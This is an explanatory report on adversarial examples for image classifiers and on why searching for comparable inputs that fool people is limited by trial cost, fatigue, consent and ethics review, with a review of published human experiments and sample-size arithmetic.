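# How cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review limit the search for inputs that fool people

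## What a search for inputs that fool people involves

An adversarial example is an input that an optimisation procedure has changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The usual example, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, although the two pictures look identical. Researchers first reported the effect in 2013, and most leading image classifiers have proved susceptible to it.

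Weaknesses of this kind are much harder to look for in people than in neural networks. An attacker can test a network on as many pictures as the available computers allow, but people expect payment, get tired and can walk out, and rules on consent, deception and distress protect them.

### Finding one in a network

Write x for the original picture, y for its correct label and f(x) for the network's answer. The attacker looks for a set of changes δ, one number for each pixel value, such that

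f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition means that the network gets the altered picture wrong, and the second keeps the alteration small. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker allows, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the change. Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), no pixel value may move by more than ε. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a faint change to all of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the maximum norm with ε = 8/255, the most common setting for small test images, which allows a change of eight steps on a brightness scale of 255, or about 3%.

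An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, and a standard network then labelled the bananas a crocodile.

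An attacker with full access to the network finds δ by calculus. Let L be a score that rises as the network's answer gets worse. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ, one component of the gradient, is the rate at which the score rises as pixel value i goes up. Under the maximum norm the best move is to push every value by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative, which raises the score by ε Σ|gᵢ|. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 such values. Each contributes next to nothing and the sum can still be large, which is the explanation of adversarial examples from near-linear behaviour that appears in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). Because the approximation holds only close to x, the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, steps again, and trims back any change that exceeds the budget. One calculation delivers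 all 268,203 slopes together, and this makes the search cheap.

Often the attacker cannot see inside the network and can only send it pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, distinguish three ways to proceed. The attacker can train a substitute network and use its gradients to make a picture that may also fool the original. If the network reports probabilities, the attacker can make small changes to the picture and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change. If the network reports only its top label, the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes, which can take tens of thousands of queries.

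The label-only search comes closest to what an experimenter can do with a person. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version in which the attacker picks a direction of change, moves along it until the label flips, then finds the distance to the flip by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Next the attacker tilts the direction slightly and sends one picture at that same distance. If the label is wrong, the flip is closer along the tilted direction; if the label is still right, the flip is farther away. The attacker combines many of these yes-or-no answers to estimate which way to turn.

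Xu and colleagues report results for budgets from 2,000 to 20,000 queries per picture. Their best variant, which also used hints from two substitute networks, fooled CLIP, a widely used network that links images to text, within a fixed distortion limit for 48.7% of pictures after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000. Without the hints, the figures were 16.2% and 30.7%. The test set held 1,000 pictures, so a full run of one method at 10,000 queries per picture came to ten million queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives fewer than 100 queries as an example of a limited budget.

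### Why the method does not carry over to people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that gradient methods need the architecture and parameters of the system under attack, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. The experimenter can only ask people questions and record their answers, under worse conditions than those of an attacker who sees only a model's output labels. The same person may answer differently when shown the same picture again, so one wrong answer proves little and the experimenter has to estimate a probability from repeated showings. Earlier pictures also affect later answers. Someone who has just seen twenty near-copies of a photograph does not judge the twenty-first afresh.

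The human counterpart of a query is a trial, one presentation of a stimulus to one person with one recorded response. The task is often a forced choice, in which the person must pick one of the listed answers, so the chance of guessing correctly is known (50% if the answers are "cat" and "dog"). Each trial uses the paid time of a consenting adult. The volunteers of Elsayed and colleagues each completed between 140 and 950 trials over many pictures, while the smallest budget in the tests of Xu and colleagues was 2,000 queries for a single picture.

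Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people give to the unaltered picture. If an adversarial example instead had to be a picture that machines and people label differently, or one whose changes no person could perceive, nobody could make one for people, whatever people's weaknesses were. Using the original label as the standard assumes that the change is too small to turn a cat into a real picture of a dog. That is reasonable for faint changes but less so as ε, the maximum size of the change, grows.

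### Two routes that remain

The first route is open-loop search, in which the experimenter fixes the stimuli before people see them and does not use the responses to improve them. The experimenter instead attacks a surrogate model, a neural network that stands in for the person. The gradient search on the surrogate can run for as long as computing resources allow, and the experimenter then shows people the results. Google DeepMind (2024), for example, showed volunteers pairs of pictures altered to fool a network and asked which looked more like a cat.

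Searching on a surrogate, a neural network that stands in for people, lets experimenters do nearly all of the work before they have to pay any participants. However, the search can only find flaws that people share with the surrogate. Lee and colleagues note that even between networks, the method works best if the surrogate's training data closely resemble the target's, and no surrogate's training data closely resemble what a person sees while growing up. Experimenters can narrow the gap somewhat by attacking several networks together, since a picture that fools five of them is more likely to fool a sixth, and by blurring the surrogate's input in the way that the eye blurs the edge of the visual field. Elsayed and colleagues did both, but large differences remain. For example, the visual cortex has dense feedback connections, which the networks in their study lacked.

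The second route is closed-loop search, in which people's responses guide the choice of the next stimuli, as when an optician swaps lenses, asks "better or worse?" and uses the answer to pick the next lens. Psychologists have formal versions of this. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a computer proposes a variation on the current stimulus, and the person's choice between the two decides where the search goes next. The search can also pass from one person to another. In an experiment in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), each participant saw a board of sixteen red and blue tiles with one tile covered and guessed its colour, which produced the board that the next participant saw.

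These experimenters wanted to map what people expect, not to fool them. An attacker could use the same method by asking participants a different question. It could find human flaws that no network shares, which an open-loop search cannot do. But every step requires at least one trial. One pass over the sixteen tiles took sixteen trials, and one pass over a photograph, changing one pixel value at a time, would take 268,203. A closed-loop search on people therefore has to be limited to a few adjustable properties, and it will miss any flaws that depend on others.

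### Adversarial examples and other exploits

People are easy enough to fool by other means. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) mention camouflage and disguise in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and they prefer to define "adversarial example" as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. This definition suits their subject, computer security, because an attacker has no reason to make only faint changes. Wichmann and Geirhos want to keep the narrow definition. An illusion such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, depends on one particular figure, whereas an attacker can turn practically any photograph into an adversarial example for a network.

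In this report, "adversarial example" keeps its narrow sense of an input with a slight, optimised change, while "exploit" means any input that reliably makes a person misperceive, misjudge or react against their own interest. Exploits need not be subtle or come from an optimisation procedure. They include visual illusions, misleading arguments that reliably persuade, and flickering light that sets off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

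An open-loop search, which runs without feedback from people, can still produce images that influence them. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) used vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to optimise images for appeal. People then picked the optimised versions substantially more often than the originals. The search did not require the changes to be faint.

### What a null result means

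Suppose that a study reports that altered pictures hardly affected anyone. Let w(δ) be the probability that people answer wrongly on seeing x + δ, and let δ̂ be the best change that the experimenters found. Sampling error aside, the study has measured the left-hand side of

w(δ̂) ≤ max w(δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

while the reader wants to know the right-hand side. A low number on the left is what one would see if people were robust. One would also see it if people were vulnerable and the search was poor. So when a study finds that people were hardly affected, is that a fact about people or about how hard anyone was able to try?

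Salvatore and colleagues call a network's measured robustness an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist. Computing the exact value is intractable in general, so researchers rely on searches. These have often been too weak, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. Those corrections needed a better algorithm and some computer time, whereas correcting a study of people needs new volunteers, more money and usually a new approval, so an overestimate of human robustness could stand for much longer.

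The literature on people mostly qualifies its claims about human robustness. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least" that the perturbations which fool networks do not fool people. Open-loop evidence can support only the second, weaker claim. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time to look: such people may be fundamentally more robust, or they may be highly vulnerable to adversarial examples that do not transfer from this kind of network. Wichmann and Geirhos propose a "crocodile conjecture" that people have no adversarial examples, but they grant that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

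Four limits restrict how hard anyone can try.

- **Cost:** every trial takes paid time, so the budget caps the number of questions that a search can ask.
- **Fatigue:** attention falls during a session, so later answers carry less information about the stimulus than earlier ones.
- **Consent:** participants must agree beforehand on the basis of some account of what will happen, and they may leave whenever they like.
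- **Ethics review:** an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people (in the United States an institutional review board, or IRB), can refuse a stimulus or a deception before the first trial takes place.

Cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review limit the search for some kinds of exploit more than others. They are mostly not a problem for illusions, since a good one is harmless and works on nearly everybody the first time they see it. Slight changes to photographs of cats and bananas are also harmless, so an ethics board has little reason to object to them. The main obstacles there are cost and fatigue, because the effects on people are likely to be small and the number of possible changes is enormous. Consent is the difficulty with persuasion, because a message can't be tested fairly on someone who knows it is meant to mislead. A handful of trials might be enough to learn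 something about seizure-inducing flicker, so money is hardly an obstacle, but outside a clinic no ethics board is likely to let an experimenter look for a stronger version.

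## What the published experiments tried, and on how many people

Researchers describe an attack on a network by its query budget, and one can describe how much searching was done in experiments on people in much the same way. The relevant details are the number of people, the number of trials each completed, the size of the change to the pictures, and whether the experimenters used people's answers to make better pictures. The best-known experiments all concern vision.

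### Heavily altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people from their own institute who had no part in the team's projects. The photographs showed three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The team altered each photograph until ten networks together classified it as the other category in its pair, with a perturbation budget of ε = 32 on the brightness scale of 255, four times the common setting of 8. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and the volunteer pressed one of two buttons. The team rushed the volunteers deliberately, because people who can take their time get almost every clean photograph right, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

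Any heavy change might cause errors by making the picture worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer fits the picture, and it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one, and Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment uses the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence here.

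Most volunteers worked on more than one pair of categories, giving 91 combinations of a person and a pair. Accuracy was lower with the proper pattern than with the flipped one in only 61 of them.

In another condition, neither button was correct. A volunteer sorting cats from dogs might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered (this time by up to ε = 40) to push the networks towards "dog". Volunteers chose the targeted animal more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and the same held for the other two pairs. This is better evidence than the extra errors, because simply damaging a picture of an aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The preference was statistically reliable among the faster answers but not among the slowest third.

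Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog task on 50 people recruited online, with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the proper pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. They concede that part of the effect may come from the pattern covering up parts of the picture people need to tell a cat from a dog.

### Faint changes and no time limit

To test smaller changes to the pictures, Veerabadran and colleagues also changed the question. Each participant saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them by identifying it. The team ran this task in three forms on 1,174 people, roughly 100 for each category or pair of categories. Each person completed 104 trials, including eight attention checks, which leaves about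 113,000 scored answers across perturbation limits of ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16 on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels.

In two of the forms, people may judge image quality instead of the category. If one version of a cat photograph is more cat-like to a network and the other less so, people may prefer the sharper one. If the rival version carries a mirror-image pattern of changes, they may notice which picture looks more distorted. The remaining form avoids both problems. A participant might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and one towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Somebody who merely liked the cleaner picture would pick the same one both times. The drawback is that the question borders on nonsense, and different people may have understood it differently.

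At ε = 2, a change of less than 1% of the brightness range, people picked the version that matched the question on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. People's preference for the matching version grew with ε and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four values of ε.

The 52% measured at ε = 2 is a slight lean in a choice between two pictures of omelettes, not the rate at which people mistake one thing for another. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed altered pictures one at a time and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The lean is too small to detect in any one participant. If the trials were evenly divided, each person gave about 24 answers at each budget, and two percentage points of 24 answers is half an answer. The lean appears only when the answers of hundreds of people are combined.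 It also followed the networks only loosely. Across pictures, the rank correlation between people's lean and that of a network outside the search was between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order.

Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong benefit from blurring the surrogate's input to imitate the eye, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important for fooling people.

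### Surrogates that are themselves hard to fool

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by using a different surrogate, a network that had undergone adversarial training. Developers attack such a network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. This makes the network harder to fool, and an attack that does succeed tends to leave changes that people can make sense of, such as a hint of a beak or a paw.

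The team recruited 119 people through an online labour market. Each session had 130 trials, 100 for the main test and 30 for practice and checking. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no burst of patterns afterwards, and participants chose among nine kinds of animal, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. At a budget of 30, measured in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the search targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time.

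An ordinary network of the same design, attacked under the same limit on changes to the picture, yielded pictures that hardly affected people. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, did not help either. The larger effects changed little when Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

The search used little computing time and no human answers. It took between 200 and 2,000 gradient steps per picture, depending on how large a change was allowed, and a single graphics processor finished a batch of 100 pictures within five minutes, or three seconds each. Gaziv and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds because the surrogate network they used to probe human vision is an imperfect copy of it. The changes typically had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as a second network of the surrogate's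 kind. The researchers do not know whether the surrogate finds every weakness of this sort that people have, or how often it points to one that people lack.

### Putting the perturbation sizes on one scale

It is tempting to set the 90% of Gaziv and colleagues beside the 52% of Veerabadran and colleagues and conclude that a better surrogate accounts for the difference. Unfortunately the tasks differ, and so do the sizes of the changes. Dividing an ℓ2 budget by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change per value (the root-mean-square, or RMS). Gaziv and colleagues used colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1:

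n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528

RMS change = ‖δ‖₂ / √n = 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

On a scale of 255, that is about 20. Veerabadran and colleagues used the maximum norm, under which the RMS change cannot exceed ε. Their faintest pictures therefore had an RMS change of at most 2, a tenth of what Gaziv and colleagues allowed, and their strongest, at ε = 16, had at most 16.

By contrast, the budget of 32 used by Elsayed and colleagues permits an RMS change of up to 32, more than the 20 of Gaziv and colleagues, yet their volunteers made only a few extra errors, so size alone can't explain the difference in results. The comparison is rough because the volunteers of Elsayed and colleagues chose between two answers instead of nine, saw the pictures for a third of the time, and had their view cut off by the random patterns.

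The conversion also doesn't make the two norms equivalent, because an RMS change of 20 is an average. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, the search could turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of about 17 by 17, and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. Under a maximum-norm budget of 20, no pixel value could change by more than 20. Gaziv and colleagues report that typical photographs in ImageNet, the large labelled collection they drew from, are about 130 apart, so their ℓ2 budget of 30 allowed less than a quarter of that distance. They also report that people still recognise objects after random changes of up to about 30.

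A sceptic can say that changes of this size turn the picture of a dog into a picture of a bird, so people who answer "bird" are right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view of their own results in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked an adversarially trained network with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, and showed the pictures that fooled it to a small group of people. They estimate from the answers that people would give the original label to about 90% of all the attacked pictures, including those that did not fool the network. They call the remaining tenth invalid because the original label no longer fits the picture, so neither a person nor a network should be marked wrong for rejecting it.

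Gaziv and colleagues describe much the same kind of event as a hidden passage, or "wormhole", from one percept to another. Both descriptions fit the data, and the choice between them depends on what makes an answer wrong. Elsayed and colleagues' test is whether a person with unlimited time would still give the original label. Many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures might fail that test, though 800 milliseconds is too short a look to be sure. The pictures would still interest an attacker, who cares about what people end up believing they saw.

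### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks and asked people to guess the network's answer. The experiments were large, with 200 participants in most cases, but they did not search for inputs that fool people. The paper is often cited as evidence that people and networks share their mistakes.

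The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Participants saw each pattern with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another pattern, and picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. People still agreed with the network more often than chance when they could choose from all 48 labels, when the instructions just asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine, and when they were tested on eight patterns that look like television static.

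Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this reading in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* According to Veerabadran and colleagues' summary, the critics hold that the agreement is weak and depends on which adversarial images the experimenter picks and how the experiment is designed. Zhou and Firestone's figures give some support to the point about design. With a random label as the alternative, people preferred the network's label for 45 of the 48 patterns (94%). When the alternative was the network's second choice, for example "pretzel" instead of "bagel", the share fell to 71%, although the patterns and the network were the same.

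A more basic limitation for the search for human weaknesses is that hardly anyone in these experiments was fooled. The abstract patterns have no correct label, so no answer could be wrong. In an experiment with 100 altered handwritten digits, participants were not allowed to choose the digit's original identity. Of the participants, 89% matched the network's error more often than chance would predict. This is evidence of what the altered digits resemble, but the participants may still have recognized the original digits. Veerabadran and colleagues add that when changes are this conspicuous, a person can make an educated guess at how someone else would answer.

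### Fitting networks to particular people

None of these teams used people's answers to improve the pictures, but an earlier study used monkeys' neural responses. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2020) fitted a network to the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to make noticeable changes that pushed pictures towards a chosen category and shifted the judgments of both monkeys and people.

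Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made more use of human answers. They generated new handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, instead of altering existing ones. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. At each step they nudged the picture so that one classifier would label it, say, a 3 and another would label it a 7. The result lies near the border between the two digits. Because it has no original, there is no ε to report, and it is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

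Before the main experiment, 276 people gave 135,240 answers to the simpler question of whether a picture showed a digit at all. The team trained a network on these answers and used it to steer the generator away from scribbles. Then 246 people named the digits in 19,943 of the resulting pictures, in 116,715 trials. People disagreed to some extent on more than half of the pictures.

That comes to fewer than six answers per picture, which makes one of the measures fragile. Wei and colleagues count a picture as successful if at least 80% of the answers fall on the two intended digits and each digit gets at least 10%. With six answers, each one counts for about 17%, so one accidental answer can make a clear 3 count as ambiguous. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, which people confuse anyway, but below 3% for 7 and 8.

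The team next retrained their classifiers to predict people's answers. Training on the whole group's answers raised accuracy by about 20%. Fitting a separate classifier to each person added about 5% more and improved accuracy for 241 of the 246 people. An attacker could use one of these individual classifiers as a surrogate for that person and search it for as long as they liked.

Wei and colleagues brought 18 people into the laboratory in six groups of three and tested every pair within each group, for a total of 18 pairs. Each person first named about 500 digits, and the team fitted a classifier to the answers. For each pair, the team then generated about 180 new pictures meant to look like one digit to the first person and another digit to the second. Each person belonged to two pairs, so they saw about 360 of these pictures.

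The new pictures split the pairs between the two intended digits 3% more often than the first-round pictures had. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by 12%. The second increase is better evidence that the personal fitting worked, because any ambiguous picture will split some pairs, but predicting who will say 3 and who will say 7 requires knowing something about those two people. The degree of control was still modest. If the first-round pictures favoured neither direction, the share would have risen from 50% to about 62%, and in more than a third of the splits each person would still have given the answer meant for the other.

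The loop ran once for these 18 people. Their answers in the first round shaped the pictures in the second, and the experiment ended there. A query attack on a network makes a new adjustment after each batch of answers, many times over. Wei and colleagues sketch a method closer to that but leave it for future work. The computer would generate the pictures that bring out the most variation between individuals, and the new answers would be fed back into training.

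### Sample sizes in 2026

More recent studies have not been larger. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) collected 10,080 judgments from 60 people, 168 from each, on 1,008 generated pictures. They looked for pictures that two adversarially trained networks confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car", and then asked people which of the two labels fitted. They were not trying to fool people.

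The four networks in the search matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which Reznik and colleagues describe as approximately chance. The average over the four has to be 50%, because the two networks behind each picture always favour opposite labels, so one matches the participant and the other does not. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks of this general type worked very well for Gaziv and colleagues, but if they still differ from people by this much, a search that relies on them will probably miss some confusions that people are prone to.

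In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested five people. Borji wanted to change images so much that people would no longer recognise the object but the network would still classify it correctly. Borji couldn't get data from a large crowd, so most of the comparisons used other networks in place of people, and the paper clearly labels them as stand-ins. At a large perturbation size, one stand-in still recognised 48.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the network under attack stayed at 100%. The five participants also did worse than the network under attack, but so small a group gives only a rough measure of what people see, and results from other networks can't establish it.

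### The experiments side by side

The table gives the sizes of changes on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The row for Zhou and Firestone covers only their first experiment, and the row for Veerabadran and colleagues covers the version with two rival targets.

| Experiment | Task and viewing time | People | Trials per person | Size of change | Did answers steer the pictures? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
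| Elsayed and colleagues | Two labels, 63 or 71 ms | 38 | 140 to 950 | At most 32 (40 where neither label was correct) | No | Errors 4 to 9 points above the flipped control |
| Zhou and Firestone | Guess the network's label | 200 | 48 | No original picture | No | 74% agreement, chance 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Pick one of two versions, no time limit | 389 | 104 | At most 2, 4, 8 or 16 | No | 52% at ε = 2, chance 50%; a network reached 85.3% |
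| Gaziv and colleagues | Nine labels, 200 ms | 119 | 130 per session | RMS of about 20 (ℓ2 budget of 30) | No | About 90% of answers wrong; about 60% on target, chance 11% |
| Wei and colleagues, naming digits | Ten labels, no time limit | 246 | 500 | No original picture | Only through the filter for scribbles | Some disagreement on over half of the pictures |
| Wei and colleagues, steering pairs | Two rounds of naming digits | 18 | About 860 | No original picture | Yes, one update | 3% more splits; 12% more of the splits in the intended direction |
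| Reznik and colleagues | Two labels, no time limit | 60 | 168 | No original picture | No | 17 other networks matched people 67.3% of the time; people matched each other 81.3% |

No participant in the table completed a thousand trials, and those trials were spread over many pictures. Someone attacking a network counts queries per picture, often in the thousands. Gaziv and colleagues kept any picture that at least two people had judged. Wei and colleagues had about six answers for each digit, and Reznik and colleagues had ten for each picture. Zhou and Firestone had 200 for each pattern, but they used a fixed set of patterns and did not try to improve them.

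The work of Reznik and colleagues allows a direct comparison because their search used no gradients and so could in principle run on human answers. It adjusted only 130 numbers, which a generator turned into a picture, whereas a search over raw pixels would have to adjust tens of thousands. Each run tried 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, and the team initially made 2,688 runs. Two networks therefore had to evaluate up to 29.6 million pictures, while people made 10,080 judgments. If a participant had replaced the networks and judged one candidate per trial, the 168 trials would have run out in the eighth round of the first run.

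Of the teams in the table, only Wei and colleagues used people's answers to tailor new pictures to them, and those pictures were blurry 3s and 7s. The other teams mostly wanted to know how far networks resemble people, and for that purpose it makes sense to fix the pictures in advance and show them to as many people as the budget allows. Wei and colleagues would like to extend their method to emotion recognition and memory for scenes, but they say the limited number of trials one person can supply is an obstacle.

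## What a trial costs and how many a search needs

An experimenter who has used up one participant can recruit another, so in a search spread over many people the limit becomes the bill. If the search consists of comparisons between stimuli, the bill comes to

cost = C × n × t × (w / 3600) × (1 + f) / k

Here C is the number of comparisons, n is the number of trials for each comparison, t is the length of a trial in seconds and w is the hourly wage. The recruitment platform's fee, as a fraction of wages, is f, and k is the share of the data that the experimenter keeps after excluding careless participants. Of these, n matters most, because detecting a weak effect can take a hundred times as many trials as detecting a strong one.

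### Wages and fees

Many experimenters recruit through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, they must pay participants at least $8 an hour and should pay at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of a third of that pay for universities and non-profits, and about 43% for companies. An hour at the recommended rate therefore costs an academic $16 and a company $17.14. Experimenters don't pay for participants who give up or run out of time. Prolific suggests paying more for tiring tasks or unusual participants, but very high rewards can bias the sample, and some universities cap them.

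Veerabadran and colleagues paid between $8 and $15 an hour, depending on how hard they expected the task to be. They had 1,174 people compare pairs of faintly altered photographs, with 104 trials each. If each trial took five seconds and everyone earned $12 an hour, the wages would have come to about $2,000. That is cheap for one of the larger experiments in the field, but it paid for only one test of a fixed set of pictures.

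Actual hourly pay can differ a lot from the plan. Experimenters usually set a flat payment based on a guess at how long the task will take, so quick participants earn more per hour while the bill stays the same. *Visual Persuasion* targeted $12 an hour, but participants earned an average of $26.47 an hour in its first experiment and $14.12 in its second. People in the first experiment must have needed only about 45% of the expected time, so putting their actual speed and the target wage into the formula would have underestimated the bill by more than half.

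### How many trials one comparison takes

Suppose that people choose between two stimuli and that, without any real effect, they would pick each one half the time. In n independent trials, the observed share varies around the true share with a standard deviation of about √(0.25/n). An experimenter who wants to mistake chance for a real effect only 5% of the time has to ignore anything within 1.96 standard deviations of 50%. To detect a true bias δ four times out of five, the true share must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond that line. Therefore

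δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25 / n)

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ²

Detecting a bias of 2 percentage points, which Veerabadran and colleagues measured for their faintest changes, takes about 4,900 trials, while detecting a bias of 10 points takes about 196. The table shows the price at five seconds a trial and $12 an hour, assuming no data is thrown away.

| True share choosing one stimulus | Trials per comparison | Wages, one comparison | Wages, 10,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons with the academic fee |
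|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $327 | $3.27 million | $4.36 million |
| 52% | 4,900 | $82 | $817,000 | $1.09 million |
| 55% | 784 | $13.07 | $131,000 | $174,000 |
| 60% | 196 | $3.27 | $32,700 | $43,600 |

Ten thousand comparisons is a reasonable number for a search. It is one of the query budgets Xu and colleagues allowed for attacking a network with a single picture.

Detecting a bias half as large costs four times as much, so a search is usually most expensive at the start, when its leads are weak. Once the experimenter has a picture that sways 60% of people, each further comparison costs about as much as a cup of coffee. Getting to that picture from one that sways 52% could take most of the budget, and a better picture may not exist.

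These counts assume independent trials, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes m trials and any two of their answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 trials per person and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so the experiment needs nearly three times as many trials. The problem is worse when someone judges the same picture repeatedly, because people remember it. The safest way to collect 4,900 trials on one comparison is to find 4,900 people and ask each once. They can judge other pictures in the same session, so wages need not rise, but the experimenter needs several times more people than most of the published experiments used. Inattentive answers further increase the number of trials needed.

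In one *Visual Persuasion* experiment with a normal budget, fifty people made 1,600 choices between images that three optimisation methods had produced. They chose the methods' images 52%, 51% and 48% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. If the pairings were evenly balanced, each method appeared in about 1,067 trials, which by the formula above is enough to detect a bias of about 4.3 points. The whole project used more than 1.8 million requests to AI models and about 5,100 human judgments. *Visual Persuasion* lists as a limitation that its human studies lacked the power to detect small differences between the methods.

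Even if none of the 10,000 comparisons had any real effect, about 500 would pass the 5% test by chance, half of them in the direction the attacker wanted. Retesting those 250 false leads at 4,900 trials each would add only about $20,000 in wages to the original $817,000.

A search could need fewer trials than these totals suggest, because an experimenter doesn't have to settle every comparison before moving on. They could drop a hopeless candidate after thirty trials, or make many quick, unreliable comparisons and rely on the errors to cancel out. Label-only attacks on networks work this way, and psychologists have several methods that save trials using the same idea.

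### Letting each answer choose the next question

The oldest of these methods, the adaptive staircase, suits a search with one adjustable quantity, such as the strength of a given change to a picture. The participant tries to tell the altered picture from the original. After two correct answers in a row, the computer makes the change fainter, and after any wrong answer, it makes the change stronger. The strength settles where the participant has a 50% chance of getting two answers in a row right, which means about a 71% chance of getting each one right (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Most trials therefore fall near this threshold, where they are informative, rather than on changes that everybody or nobody can see. Researchers can use a staircase to find how strong a given change must be for people to notice it, but not to decide which change to try.

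Preferential Bayesian optimisation can handle several adjustable quantities. After each choice between two stimuli, the computer updates its estimate of how strongly people would favour every possible stimulus, and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then presents the pair expected to be most informative, or the pair most likely to contain an improvement. Each choice also improves the estimates for similar stimuli, so the method does not need hundreds of trials on each. This works less well as the number of adjustable quantities rises, because the tested stimuli become too different for a choice about one to improve the estimates for others.

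Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2008, needs no such statistical estimate. The participant keeps either the current stimulus or a randomly altered copy, whichever better fits a description such as "lavender", and the computer then alters the winner. Write π(x) for how well stimulus x fits the description. If people choose the new stimulus x* over the current x with probability

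π(x*) / (π(x) + π(x*))

then the chain of chosen stimuli will, in the long run, visit each colour in proportion to how well it fits. The method is slow for two reasons that *Gibbs Sampling with People* sets out. Each two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, and the experimenter has to guess a good size for the random alterations. If they are too small the chain crawls, and if they are too large it has trouble homing in on the best examples.

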